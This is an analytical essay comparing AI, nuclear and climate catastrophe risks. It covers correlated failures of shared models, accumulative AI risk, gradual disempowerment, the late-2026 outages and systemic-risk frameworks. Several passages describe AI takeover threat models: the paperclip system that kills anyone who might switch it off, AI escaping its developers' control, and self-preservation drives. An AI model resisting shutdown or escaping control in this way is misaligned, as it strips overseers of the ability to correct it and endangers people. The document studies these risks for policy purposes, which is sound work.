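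There is much less evidence that disasters use up the money and attention that AI regulation needs. They could, because the same ministers and legislators handle both, and floods and fires are more urgent than rules about future models. But crises don't always stop regulation. The European Union negotiated its AI Act between 2021 and 2024, during a pandemic, a war in Ukraine and an energy crisis, and its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026, during what the IEA calls the "largest energy shock in history". This is only one law, and other governments may have less capacity than the EU.

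### A crop-advice model in a bad year

The two threats might combine in farming. In a hypothetical case, several companies sell apps that tell farmers when to plant and which seeds to use, and all the apps rely on the same model, so a flaw in it could affect all their advice. The danger would be much smaller if the companies used different models, and smaller if few farmers used the apps. Galaz and colleagues note that many small farmers lack access to such technology. But large farms have the most to gain from automation, and they grow much of the grain that countries export.

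An AI model that recommends when to plant crops can give bad advice in a season unlike any in its training data. If the rains start early and then stop, for example, the model might recommend planting too soon. Developers could prevent this by testing the model on unusual years, or by having it withhold advice when conditions are too unfamiliar.

Farmers would still have to follow the advice. Those who know their land well or have a local adviser might wait for steadier rain. A food-security expert warned Schön and colleagues that this protection could weaken if farmers unlearn older techniques. After sowing, replanting is expensive and may be too late.

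The shared model matters most at the next step because it can give many regions bad advice in the same season. Suppose there are ten farming regions, and an unusual season gives a model a 10% chance of making a serious mistake. If each region uses a separate, independent model, the chance that at least five get bad advice that season is about 0.2%. If all ten use one model that is either right everywhere or wrong everywhere, the chance is 10%. On average, one region in ten gets bad advice in both cases, but the shared model makes a global shortage much more likely. Regional differences in weather would limit this effect, since advice that is wrong in one place may be harmless in another.

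The size of the shortage depends on how many farms are affected. If the advice reduced yields by 10% on 30% of the world's cropland, the world would lose 3% of its harvest, less than half the yearly loss in the smallest nuclear war that Xia and colleagues modelled. A 3% loss would matter most if bad weather had already reduced the harvest by, say, 8%. Even then, famine would depend on whether governments released grain from storage, kept trade open and helped poor households buy food.

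The failure would probably last only one season, because farmers would stop trusting the apps or developers would correct the model. But bad weather could hide the mistake, since everyone could blame the weather for the poor harvest. Sabotage would be hard to notice for the same reason. Companies could guard against this by leaving some comparable fields outside the system and checking whether they did better.

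### Is the link strong enough to change the rankings?

AI will probably not change where climate change ranks among these risks. Data centres' emissions are too small to do so, and the possible savings are larger but still modest. If AI cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes every year from 2035 to 2100, it would prevent about 0.04 °C of warming. With the Grantham researchers' highest figure, it would prevent about 0.16 °C. The IEA's estimate excludes breakthroughs that AI might help to make, such as much cheaper clean energy. These could matter far more than the savings from existing tools, but nobody can yet say how much.

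Whether the climate link should change AI's ranking depends on what the ranking measures. The link gives little reason to change estimates of the chance that a very capable system takes control, since neither extra emissions nor bad crop advice makes that much more likely. It gives a somewhat better reason to count AI as something that makes food and power crises worse. But each step from bad crop advice to a food crisis could fail to happen, and no one has measured how strongly one step leads to the next. The case would be much stronger if a few models guided planting on most large farms in the main exporting countries, and their developers had not tested them on unusual seasons.

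## Can many small AI failures add up to a catastrophe?

Bad crop advice from a shared model could worsen a food crisis, but it would be very unlikely to end civilisation by itself. The same is true of most of the harm AI has done so far, from forged videos to automated fraud. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* that enough harms of this size could add up to an existential catastrophe.

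Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* AI risk. Decisive risk is the risk of a catastrophe caused by one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a very capable AI system. In the standard thought experiment, a superintelligent system with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources and kills anyone who might switch it off. Accumulative risk is the risk that many smaller AI-driven harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The outcome could be equally bad in both cases, but she suggests preventing decisive risk through central control of advanced AI development, and accumulative risk through a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find.

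### How would the damage build up?

Kasirzadeh describes four stages by which small AI failures could lead to a catastrophe. The first is a *perturbation*, such as a bug in one AI model. Its effects then *spread* to systems that rely on the model's output. Failures in different places *compound*, making each other worse and leaving less capacity for repair. Finally, society passes a threshold and makes an abrupt *transition* to a much worse state.

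Her main example is a story set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust the news or their governments, so they can't organise a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

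The argument starts from the premise that AI causes harm in several systems at once. It already does, but the scenario also includes losses far greater than any so far.

The harms must also interact. For example, people who have seen many forged videos may ignore a genuine emergency warning. But weak links between systems add little to the total damage, as the branching models of cascades showed. Kasirzadeh gives no estimate of how strong these links are, and says researchers still need to simulate them.

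The argument also requires each harm to leave society less able to cope with the next. Some harms do the opposite. For example, a company that loses money to hackers will often improve its security. The argument therefore depends on whether damage builds up faster than people repair it.

The least supported premise is that a modest shock would then cause a permanent collapse. The shock in Kasirzadeh's story is not modest, because simultaneous attacks on the grids of three continents would be a disaster for a healthy society too. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as COVID-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it gives little reason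 to think a collapse would be permanent. She also mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis that is much easier to defend, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe but not an existential one.

### Why might AI systems fail together?

Society can cope with many small failures more easily if they happen at different times and places. AI could make them coincide in several ways.

Many organisations may rely on the same few models, as in the crop-advice example, so even a small fault in one model could affect them all. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), repeated reliance on similar AI recommendations may reinforce one bias across many cases. If many banks used a model that slightly underestimated the risk of one type of loan, each loan might look sound, but all the banks would lose money when more borrowers defaulted than the model predicted.

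AI agents can also pass errors to one another. Suppose five agents work in sequence, and each introduces an error into 1% of jobs. If none of them catches earlier errors, about 5% of the finished jobs contain one. If each agent catches half of the errors it receives, the figure is about 2%. But agents that run on the same model may have the same blind spots and catch very few of each other's errors.

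Trading programs can already set off one another's sales, and Kasirzadeh worries that more advanced AI could make these feedback loops faster and less stable. The flash crash of May 2010 is the usual precedent, but it also shows that people can interrupt such a loop. An automatic five-second pause in one futures market gave buyers time to return, and most share prices recovered that afternoon. US regulators later introduced trading pauses for individual shares.

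A fourth mechanism is the loss of human skills. People can switch off a faulty AI system without much harm only if someone still knows how to do its work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that these skills could decline even before AI is good enough to replace them. A firm that expects to automate a job in five years has little reason to train new people for it, and students have little reason to study for it. The resulting shortage of skilled people makes firms more dependent on AI. If this happened across a whole industry, many firms would lose their fallback at about the same time. Kulveit and colleagues present this as a likely result of market incentives and do not measure how far it has gone.

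Companies that test one model at a time could miss harms that several models cause together. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, criticises the first version of Anthropic's safety framework, from 2023, for covering only devastation "directly caused by an AI model". Several models could each stay below the danger threshold but exceed it together. She suggests simulating how models interact, but warns that the results might not carry over to the real world.

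### Could people lose control without a shock?

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route to existential catastrophe, which they call *gradual disempowerment*. It could happen without a sudden collapse or an AI system that plots to take power.

One argument is that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, firms that kept human workers would lose business to those that did not, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals. People would then lose much of the influence that comes from being needed, even if they could still vote.

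The researchers' best evidence comes from states funded by oil revenue instead of taxes. Such governments depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the need for taxes is not the only thing that keeps a government accountable.

Attempts to fix one part of the problem could worsen another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, this would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their work or taxes. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment to spread in this way between the economy, the state and culture. They also expect the incentive to replace people with AI to act on each of the three separately, so their argument combines a cascade with a common cause.

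For a long time, life might seem to be improving. People could grow richer while AI systems made more and more of the important decisions. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would eventually outbid people for land and energy, leaving many unable to afford necessities.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a simple way to keep this route separate from Kasirzadeh's. Let E be an existential outcome and C a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation in which AI plays a part. The total probability is then

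P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

Accumulative risk belongs in the first term, because society collapses before the final outcome. Gradual disempowerment can belong in the second, and a researcher who looks only for mass deaths or collapsing systems would leave it out.

### What happened in autumn 2026?

Events in late 2026 offer a small test of these ideas. AI tools were finding flaws in widely used software, and companies and governments were rushing to fix them before hackers could exploit them. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that this rush can itself cause glitches.

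In November, five large organisations had serious outages within a week. Grantham-Philips and colleagues list the causes that companies and officials gave for most of these outages. The head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, has since explained the agency's outage in more detail.

| Date | Organisation or service | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 | A failed server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
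| 13 November | US air traffic control | A badly installed router on a flawed fibre-optic line |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Patches for flaws in the programming language PHP |

The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Hackers did breach an unclassified CIA system, but nobody has connected that attack to the outages.

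### Cascade, common cause or coincidence?

Investigators can tell a cascade from a common cause or a coincidence by asking what would have prevented the failures. In a cascade, preventing the first failure would have prevented the later ones. If the failures had a common cause, preventing one would not have prevented the others, but removing the cause would have prevented them all. If they merely coincided, each would have had to be prevented separately.

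The air traffic failure was a cascade. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that a technician in El Dorado, Arkansas, forced through the installation of a router that was having trouble connecting. The resulting flood of messages made radar and communications unreliable at 17 of the country's 22 high-altitude control centres, at times on both the main and backup lines. Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026) reports that the network stabilised once the contractor, L3Harris, had blocked El Dorado and a site in Texas. This is strong evidence of a cascade, because cutting off the sources stopped the trouble elsewhere. The failure went through the early stages that Kasirzadeh describes but did not cause a lasting collapse. The FAA halted departures, and flights resumed that evening. Neither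 the FAA nor L3Harris has blamed AI.

PHP is an example of a common cause. In October, researchers used OpenAI's technology to find two critical flaws in the language, which is vital to about 70% of the world's websites, according to *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (ABC News, 2026). *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that governments and companies around the world took websites offline on 21 October. These sites closed because of the same flaws, not because other sites had closed. Most operators could choose when to go offline, which probably made the disruption much milder than a simultaneous attack would have been.

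The PHP flaws are also the only documented link between AI and the November outages. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after the October alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* that the NSA's internal network was disrupted for three days. On the second day, it was still unknown whether AI or people had found the particular flaw (Matishak, 2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). Clayton's account makes it likely that AI helped people find it, but their failed repair, rather than AI, disrupted the network. Leaving the flaw for hackers to find might have been worse.

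But hurried patching does not explain all of the week's failures. Microsoft began installing its faulty network fix in the summer, before the PHP alert, and the FAA's router was part of a long-planned replacement of copper wiring.

Whether five large outages in seven days are too many for chance depends on how common such outages are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they happen independently and average one a week. The chance of five or more in any given week is about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%. If the average is two a week, the yearly chance is about 94%. Reporters may also have covered outages at Apple and JPMorgan Chase more prominently because Microsoft and the FAA had just had theirs. Coincidence is therefore a reasonable explanation for most of the cluster.

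The events of that autumn support the claim that AI can contribute to failures in many places at once. They are little evidence that such failures make each other worse, since no one has found that one November outage aggravated another. A few months is also too short a time to tell whether society is becoming less resilient.

### Do societies repair the damage?

The main objection to the accumulative argument is that people respond to harm. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team for including only feedback that increases the risk. He thinks they treat people as passive, although new technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit the use of AI. He also expects countries to adopt AI at different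 speeds and under different rules, which would make a uniform worldwide decline less likely. His criticism of Kasirzadeh is slightly too strong, because she allows for temporary recoveries, but she still assumes that fragility increases overall, which is the point in dispute.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why repair matters. Damage to society is measured from 0 (none) to 100 (collapse). AI harms add 2 points a month, and people repair 10% of the existing damage each month. Damage levels off at 20 points, where the monthly repair of 2 points equals the new harm. If people keep repairing damage at that rate, harms of this size never add up to a collapse.

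The result is very different if damage also slows repair. Suppose the monthly repair rate falls steadily from 10% when there is no damage to zero at 100 points. Damage then levels off at about 28 points, but a shock of more than about 45 points would push it past a threshold of about 72, above which it keeps growing until society collapses. If AI harms rise from 2 points a month to 2.4, damage levels off at 40 and the threshold falls to 60, so a shock of just over 20 points is enough. If they rise above 2.5, society collapses without any shock. A modest increase in routine harm can therefore make a society much more fragile, as Kasirzadeh fears, but only if the harm also weakens people's ability to repair the damage.

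There are some reasons to think they could. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic papers and listed 13 kinds of risk and 50 sources of risk. It recorded other researchers' claims without judging them, and Kasirzadeh is a co-author, so it is not independent support for her argument. But two of the sources it lists would slow repair, because some of the harms are hard to notice and it is often unclear who is responsible for them. Even without AI, the FAA, its contractor and the router's manufacturer were still giving different accounts of the November failure more than two weeks later.

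A more worrying reason, given by Kulveit and colleagues, is that AI could weaken the means people use to push back. A strike is less effective if AI can do the strikers' work, and a government with AI surveillance might stop protests before they grow. If so, past recoveries are a less reliable guide to the future. But people still have most of this power and could use it to pass laws before they lose it.

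Resistance could also cause harm. Jedlička expects that fear of advanced AI could produce serious social conflict before the feared systems exist. His objection suggests that a smooth slide into disempowerment is less likely, but the alternative might not be peaceful.

Researchers could test the accumulative argument by recording how long it takes to recover from similar failures. If hospitals, banks and power companies took longer each year to recover from comparable outages, or if their emergency patches caused a growing number of new outages, that would suggest their ability to repair failures was weakening. If recovery times stayed the same or fell even as AI-assisted attacks became more common, Jedlička's view would look more plausible.

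## Where do systemic-risk frameworks place AI?

An AI takeover would be a catastrophe by itself, whereas many small AI failures would do most of their harm by weakening society before some other shock arrived. Anyone listing global threats therefore has to decide whether AI is a hazard, an amplifier of other hazards, or both. Many lists treat it simply as a hazard. *What could go wrong?* (Jehn, 2025) describes a review in which Sepasspour identified the eight threats mentioned most often in 31 books and 7 reports. The eight include AI, climate change, nuclear weapons, asteroids and supervolcanoes.

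Six frameworks published since 2023 focus more on how threats affect one another. Three treat AI mainly as an amplifier, and the other three treat it as both an amplifier and a hazard.

AI can amplify another risk or be a hazard in its own right. If governments dismantled every nuclear weapon, the danger from AI in nuclear command would disappear, because there AI only amplifies a risk that the weapons create. The danger that a very capable AI system might take control would remain, because such a system could use other means. Here AI itself is the hazard. Climate change also has both roles.

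### A catalogue without an entry for AI

The International Science Council and the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction have jointly catalogued 302 hazards, from flash floods to pesticides. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) examines which of these could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe. It sets the threshold for a global catastrophe at 10% of the world's population.

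They surveyed specialists from expert groups linked to the UN office and used 254 responses. For each hazard, they worked out what share of the people who answered thought it could escalate. All 26 who answered about international armed conflict said yes, which gave it a score of 100%. On flash floods, 38 said yes and 39 said no, for a score of 49%. The researchers dropped hazards with fewer than five answers and kept the ten with the most agreement:

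- gas and fine particles from volcanoes
- deadly pandemics
- microbes that resist drugs
- harmful blooms of algae
- nuclear weapons and the winter they could cause
- radioactive substances
- breakdowns of infrastructure
- threats to the "internet of things" (everyday devices with network connections)
- war between states
- damage that war does to the environment

The scores measure how much experts agreed, not how likely or how deadly a hazard is, and Stauffer and colleagues state that the order is not a ranking. The list includes harmful algal blooms, which kill fish and poison seafood, but omits asteroids and comets, although they are in the catalogue and a large one could kill far more people than a bloom.

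High agreement can also arise by chance when few experts answer. If experts as a whole were evenly split on a hazard, five picked at random would all say yes about 3% of the time. If that were true of all 302 hazards, and each drew five answers, about nine would get a unanimous yes. The problem was smaller in the real survey, because at least some hazards drew many more answers, but it is still a reason for caution about the more surprising entries.

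The catalogue had no entry for AI or climate change, so neither has an agreement score to compare with the one for nuclear weapons. Respondents pointed out that both were missing. The researchers thought they had probably been left out because each covers a collection of hazards or is still emerging. They treated the two separately, as processes that could create, change or amplify other hazards. This is the study's best-known finding about AI, and it is based on respondents' comments, the literature and the researchers' judgement.

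Stauffer and colleagues described climate change as an amplifier that disrupts food supplies and makes extreme weather and pandemics worse. They expected AI to worsen armed conflict, nuclear war and pandemics, but they also called it an existential risk in itself, partly because future systems might improve themselves or develop a drive for self-preservation. A reader who saw only the summary, which lists ten hazards and two processes, climate change and AI, could easily miss AI's second role.

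### Slow stresses and sudden triggers

Lawrence and colleagues at the Cascade Institute sort threats by speed. A *stress* is a process that lasts years or decades and makes a global system less able to recover from shocks. A *trigger* is an event lasting seconds to weeks that pushes the weakened system into crisis. In a forest fire, several seasons of drought are the stress and the lightning strike is the trigger. In the COVID-19 pandemic, the stresses included growing contact between people and wild animals, fast global travel and poor healthcare facilities. The trigger was the virus's jump to humans and its rapid spread.

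The paper draws on existing risk reports, not a poll of experts, to identify 14 stresses that act on nine systems: climate, ecology, food, energy, economy, infrastructure, health, government and world order. One stress is the "propagation of artificial intelligence", which the paper predicts will do harm through lost jobs, cyber threats, misinformation, demand for resources and arms races. The paper links AI and climate heating to six systems each, but this reveals little about which is worse because each link counts once, however strong it is.

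Two systems can also fail at about the same time from a common cause, a stress they share. Lawrence and colleagues warn that systems become fragile when their parts are too alike, a warning that applies to companies that all depend on one AI model.

Nuclear war is not among the 14 stresses. A nuclear exchange would be a trigger by these definitions, as would a sudden AI takeover, although the rivalry that might lead to a nuclear exchange falls under another stress, "geopolitical transition". The authors list only stresses because the time and place of a trigger are largely unpredictable, whereas researchers can track a stress for years. Calling AI a stress therefore doesn't imply that they think a takeover is unlikely, since the list would exclude a takeover either way.

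Systemic-risk frameworks focus on stresses on the grounds that, if these keep growing, some trigger will almost inevitably come along. This reasoning is convincing for forest fires, since nobody can prevent every lightning strike, but less convincing for nuclear war. Nine governments control the weapons, and they can make a launch harder even while relations between them worsen. The same may be true of advanced AI as long as only a few companies can build it.

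### What do the rankings measure?

The horizon scan in *One Earth* is the only one of the six frameworks that puts an AI issue first. Giuseppe Dal Prá of the Odyssean Institute and William Sutherland of the University of Cambridge led it. According to Jehn, who took part, 32 scientists submitted global issues in 2024 that they thought were getting too little attention. They narrowed 96 issues to the 15 that most of them considered most important. The journal published the results in November 2026, with 30 authors.

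The scientists looked for emerging or neglected contributors to catastrophe, which they defined roughly as the death of a quarter of humanity or severe disruption of vital systems. Cremades (2026), a co-author, reports that AI in nuclear weapons systems ranked first, followed by governments' declining capacity to act, cascading failures in the food supply, displacement caused by climate change, and the uncertain future of the ocean as a store of carbon. By his count, five of the 15 issues centre on AI and six on climate change. The other AI issues appear to be surveillance states (7th), AI in bioengineering arms races (8th), the "collapse of the truth" (9th) and autonomous weapons (14th).

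The scan favoured neglected issues, so its order doesn't measure the size of the threats. For example, satellite collisions came tenth and large-scale heat stress thirteenth, but the scientists don't necessarily consider collisions the greater threat. Nuclear war as such is not on the list, presumably because it is already well known.

An AI takeover is also missing, perhaps for the same reason, since researchers on existential risk have discussed it for decades. In all five AI issues, people use AI for something that was already dangerous, such as weapons, surveillance or propaganda. This makes AI look like an amplifier of existing dangers, but that may be a result of the question chosen for the scan. The scan is also two years old, and Cremades writes that several of its issues, including autonomous weapons and expanding surveillance, have since gone from emerging concerns to headline news.

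The World Economic Forum ranks risks by a much larger survey. The survey's 2025 edition had about 900 respondents from universities, governments, companies and civil society. The Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers three time frames. For 2026, 18% of respondents chose "geoeconomic confrontation", such as the use of trade as a weapon, and 14% chose armed conflict between states. Each respondent apparently had to choose a single risk, so these low percentages don't mean that few people worried about war.

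Respondents also rated how severe each risk would be over two years and over ten. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked near the bottom over two years, at 30th, but 5th over ten, the largest rise of any risk, according to Atelier Horizons' *wef global risks 2026 digest*. *Extreme weather events take the top spot on global risks in 2036* reports that extreme weather rose from fourth to first. Because AI's rank in this survey depends so much on the time frame, any quoted rank should include it.

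Severity in this survey does not mean the number of deaths. Respondents rated misinformation and social polarisation as more severe than extreme weather over a two-year horizon, which would be odd if they were thinking mainly of people killed. "Adverse outcomes" of AI is also a broad label, so one respondent might have had lost jobs in mind and another human extinction. Misinformation has its own entry, so some of the harm that AI does by spreading it probably counts there instead.

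The UK Ministry of Defence avoided some of this confusion in 2024 by assessing impact and uncertainty separately. Jehn reports that AI ranked first for uncertainty and competition between great powers ranked first for impact. A survey that combined impact and uncertainty into one measure of concern could rank either AI or great-power competition first, depending on how much weight it gave to uncertainty.

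### Which links do the maps show?

The World Economic Forum also publishes a map of how the risks it ranks influence one another. Inequality was the most connected risk in the 2026 edition, and Jehn's account of the 2025 map gives it a similar role. Unlike the ranking, such a map can show AI both as a source of other risks and as a result of them.

The map is based on perceptions, so a thick line between two risks would show that many respondents saw a connection, not that anyone had measured one. The test in *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* suggested that perceptions may still be informative. But respondents can draw on many past cases to judge the link between inequality and unrest, and on hardly any to judge the link between AI and nuclear war.

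The horizon scan also has a map, but its lines connect issues that belong to the same category, such as food security. Food is at the centre of many of its stories because extreme heat, changes in the ocean, a nuclear winter and the loss of a trade hub would all reduce food supplies. This does not show that food crises cause the other threats, or how much each threat would reduce supplies.

Neither map can therefore provide the numbers for a branching model, though either could help researchers choose which links to measure first.

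### Military AI and a formula for risk

The remaining two frameworks rely on experts' arguments and contain no scores. For its *Global Catastrophic Risks report 2026*, the Global Challenges Foundation invited specialists to write about each of five risks: climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and asteroids. The foundation describes these risks as deeply interconnected. The main example in the report's conclusion is the Earth itself, where the loss of a rainforest affects the climate, food and water.

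Denise Garcia (2025), a professor at Northeastern University who serves on an international commission on military AI, wrote the AI chapter. She focuses on software that analyses intelligence and recommends actions to commanders. She warns of errors and rushed decisions, and considers the use of AI in nuclear command the most serious risk.

Garcia argues that AI does most of its harm by making wars more likely or harder to control, although the table of contents makes it look like the same kind of threat as an asteroid. The chapter offers little guidance on AI outside the armed forces. The foundation gave asteroids a chapter and civilian AI none, but it did not rank its five risks, so this is no evidence that it considers asteroids the greater danger.

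The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank founded by Manhattan Project scientists in 1945, spent 18 months studying how AI affects nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, and held workshops that more than 300 people attended. It found that AI changes "the speed, scale, complexity, and interaction of risks that already exist", as Angela Kellett writes in FAS's *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, paid for the project, though FAS states that the views are its authors' own. The project did not cover climate change, so its finding can't be used to compare AI with climate change.

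The full report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), uses a formula that is common in national security:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

The threat is people or organisations with the intent and ability to do harm. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. According to FAS, AI may increase all three by making attackers more capable, adding complexity that hides flaws, and leaving less time to respond.

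Because the formula multiplies its three factors, modest changes compound. If AI raised each factor by 20%, the risk would rise by about 73%, since 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. If AI instead helped defenders enough to cut vulnerability by 20%, while still raising the other two factors by 20%, the risk would rise by only about 15%. FAS presents the formula as a rule of thumb and does not put numbers into it. The formula is useful mainly as a reminder to look for several effects of AI at once, including helpful ones.

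FAS also explains why people disagree about AI's role. It describes three views of where the technology is going:

- **Mirage.** AI is overhyped, and the main dangers are fraud, wasted money and distracted policymakers.
- **Normal technology.** AI is powerful but manageable, like electricity. People and institutions remain in charge, though they may use it badly.
- **Autonomous power.** AI may become far more capable than people and pursue goals of its own, so that it becomes a threat in its own right.

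On the second view, AI is an amplifier, because only people can be the threat and AI only changes what they can do. On the third view, AI is also a hazard. This makes the formula harder to apply, because weak oversight is a vulnerability that can produce the threat, so the two factors are no longer separate.

FAS uses both the second and third views without choosing between them, and notes that they rely on different evidence. People who think of AI as a normal technology point to how slowly institutions adopt new tools. Those who fear autonomous AI point to its rapid progress, especially in software engineering, and to arguments about how a capable system with almost any ambitious goal would behave. Some of them add that the worst risks could arrive before anyone has direct evidence of them. That may be true, but it makes their view hard to test against the alternatives.

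### How does AI's role affect the verdict?

The table summarises how the six frameworks reached their results and which role each gives to AI.

| Framework | Who contributed | Method | Where AI appears | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stauffer and colleagues | Specialists (254 responses) | Share who agreed that a hazard could escalate | Outside the ten hazards, with climate change | Both |
| *One Earth* horizon scan | 32 scientists | Reduced 96 neglected issues to 15 and ranked them | Five issues, including the first | Mainly amplifier |
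| Lawrence and colleagues | Three authors | Review of other risk reports | One of 14 unranked stresses | Amplifier |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Invited experts | Essays without scores | One of five risks, limited to military decisions | Mainly amplifier |
| Federation of American Scientists | Over 300 workshop participants | Discussion and analysis without scores | The subject of the whole project | Both |
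| World Economic Forum | Leaders and experts | Severity ratings and a map of links | 30th over two years, 5th over ten | Both |

How much an amplifier matters depends on the threats it amplifies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI makes nuclear war 20% more likely. If the chance of war over some period would otherwise be 10%, AI adds two percentage points, but if it would otherwise be 1%, AI adds only 0.2 points. Someone who thinks nuclear deterrence is very reliable should therefore worry less about AI in nuclear command, but could still worry a great deal about an AI takeover.

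An amplifier can also matter a lot by acting on many threats at once. Suppose that five independent threats each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that AI raises each to 2.4%. The chance of at least one catastrophe rises from 9.6% to 11.4%, about as much as if a sixth 2% threat were added, even though AI's effect on any single threat would look minor. This result depends on AI making all five threats worse. If it reduced two of them by the same proportion, most of the increase would disappear.

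The roles also point to different remedies. A government that sees AI as an amplifier can reduce much of the risk by managing the other threats, for instance by keeping independent checks in its warning systems or tightening security in biology laboratories. These measures would do little against an AI system that escaped its developers' control. To address that risk, a government would have to regulate the companies that build the most capable systems. FAS gives AI both roles in its framework and accordingly recommends both kinds of measures.

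All six frameworks accept that AI can make other threats worse, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six independent studies would be. Kemp, Arnscheidt and Galaz, whose work on systemic risk supports the same idea, helped write the horizon scan's 2024 preprint. Sundaram and Mani helped write the UN study. Lawrence and colleagues built their list from other organisations' reports. The organisers also chose people who already worked on global risks, many of them on the links between those risks.

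The frameworks disagree much more about whether AI is a hazard in itself, and much of the disagreement again comes from their methods. Three had no obvious place for an AI takeover because the horizon scan looked for neglected issues, Lawrence and colleagues listed only slow processes, and the Global Challenges Foundation limited its AI chapter to military decisions. None of the three found that experts considered a takeover unlikely.

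A better test would be to give AI its own entries in a catalogue like the UN's, such as one for the use of AI in weapons and another for the loss of control over a very capable system. The specialists who all agreed that international armed conflict could escalate could then say whether each of these risks could too.

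## How do the three threats compare on a single scale?

To decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on AI, nuclear weapons or emissions, a government needs all three threats measured in the same unit. The most ambitious recent attempt is by the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts that the medical journal *The Lancet* set up in 2022. Its October 2026 report ranks AI and nuclear war almost equally, climate change far below them, and obesity above all three. That order depends heavily on what the commission counted, and on probabilities from a forecasting tournament that ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

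### Years of healthy life

The commission uses the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. A death at 50 counts as 35 DALYs if the person could have lived to 85. An illness that halves a person's health for ten years counts as five.

For each threat, the researchers modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future between 2025 and 2100. They call the gap between the two *amenable* DALYs, meaning the loss that policy could still prevent. The measure therefore combines how bad a threat is with how much people could do about it. Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026) gives these totals for AI, nuclear war, climate change and obesity:

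| Threat | Amenable DALYs, 2025–2100 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion | High body weight, poor diet and lack of exercise |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion | Misuse of AI and loss of control over it |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion (133 million deaths) | The war and the famine after it |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion | Direct harm at 4.4 °C of warming compared with 1.8 °C |

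COVID-19 caused about half a billion DALYs, so the AI figure equals about 21 such pandemics and the climate figure about four. Low educational attainment (16.1 billion) and income inequality (13.8 billion) also scored higher than AI.

The commission listed 17 threats but put AI and nuclear war in a separate class because it thought only these two could cause human extinction before 2100. According to Anderson's *Is The World Ending?* (2026), it left out asteroids and supervolcanoes as too unlikely in that time. The report therefore ranks threats in two ways, by the worst that could happen and by avoidable loss. The two rankings can differ because obesity harms huge numbers of people every year, whereas extinction is very unlikely.

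### What do 133 million nuclear deaths mean?

The commission considered both severity and likelihood for AI and nuclear war. The 133 million deaths are thus an average over many possible futures, most of which have no large nuclear war. The average is about 1.5% of a world population of 9 billion.

Very different dangers can produce that average, such as a 1.5% chance of a war that kills everyone or a 15% chance of one that kills a tenth of humanity. In Xia and colleagues' famine study, the largest war kills about 5.7 billion people and the smallest about 280 million. A 2.3% chance of the first or a 47% chance of the second would each give 133 million expected deaths. A government that feared the smallest war might concentrate on India and Pakistan and on keeping food trade open, while one that feared the largest would put more effort into cutting the American and Russian arsenals.

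The figures also work out to about 70 DALYs per nuclear death. That is more years of healthy life than the average person has left, so the nuclear total probably includes illness and injury among survivors. At the same rate, the AI figure would equal about 148 million deaths.

### What counts as malicious AI?

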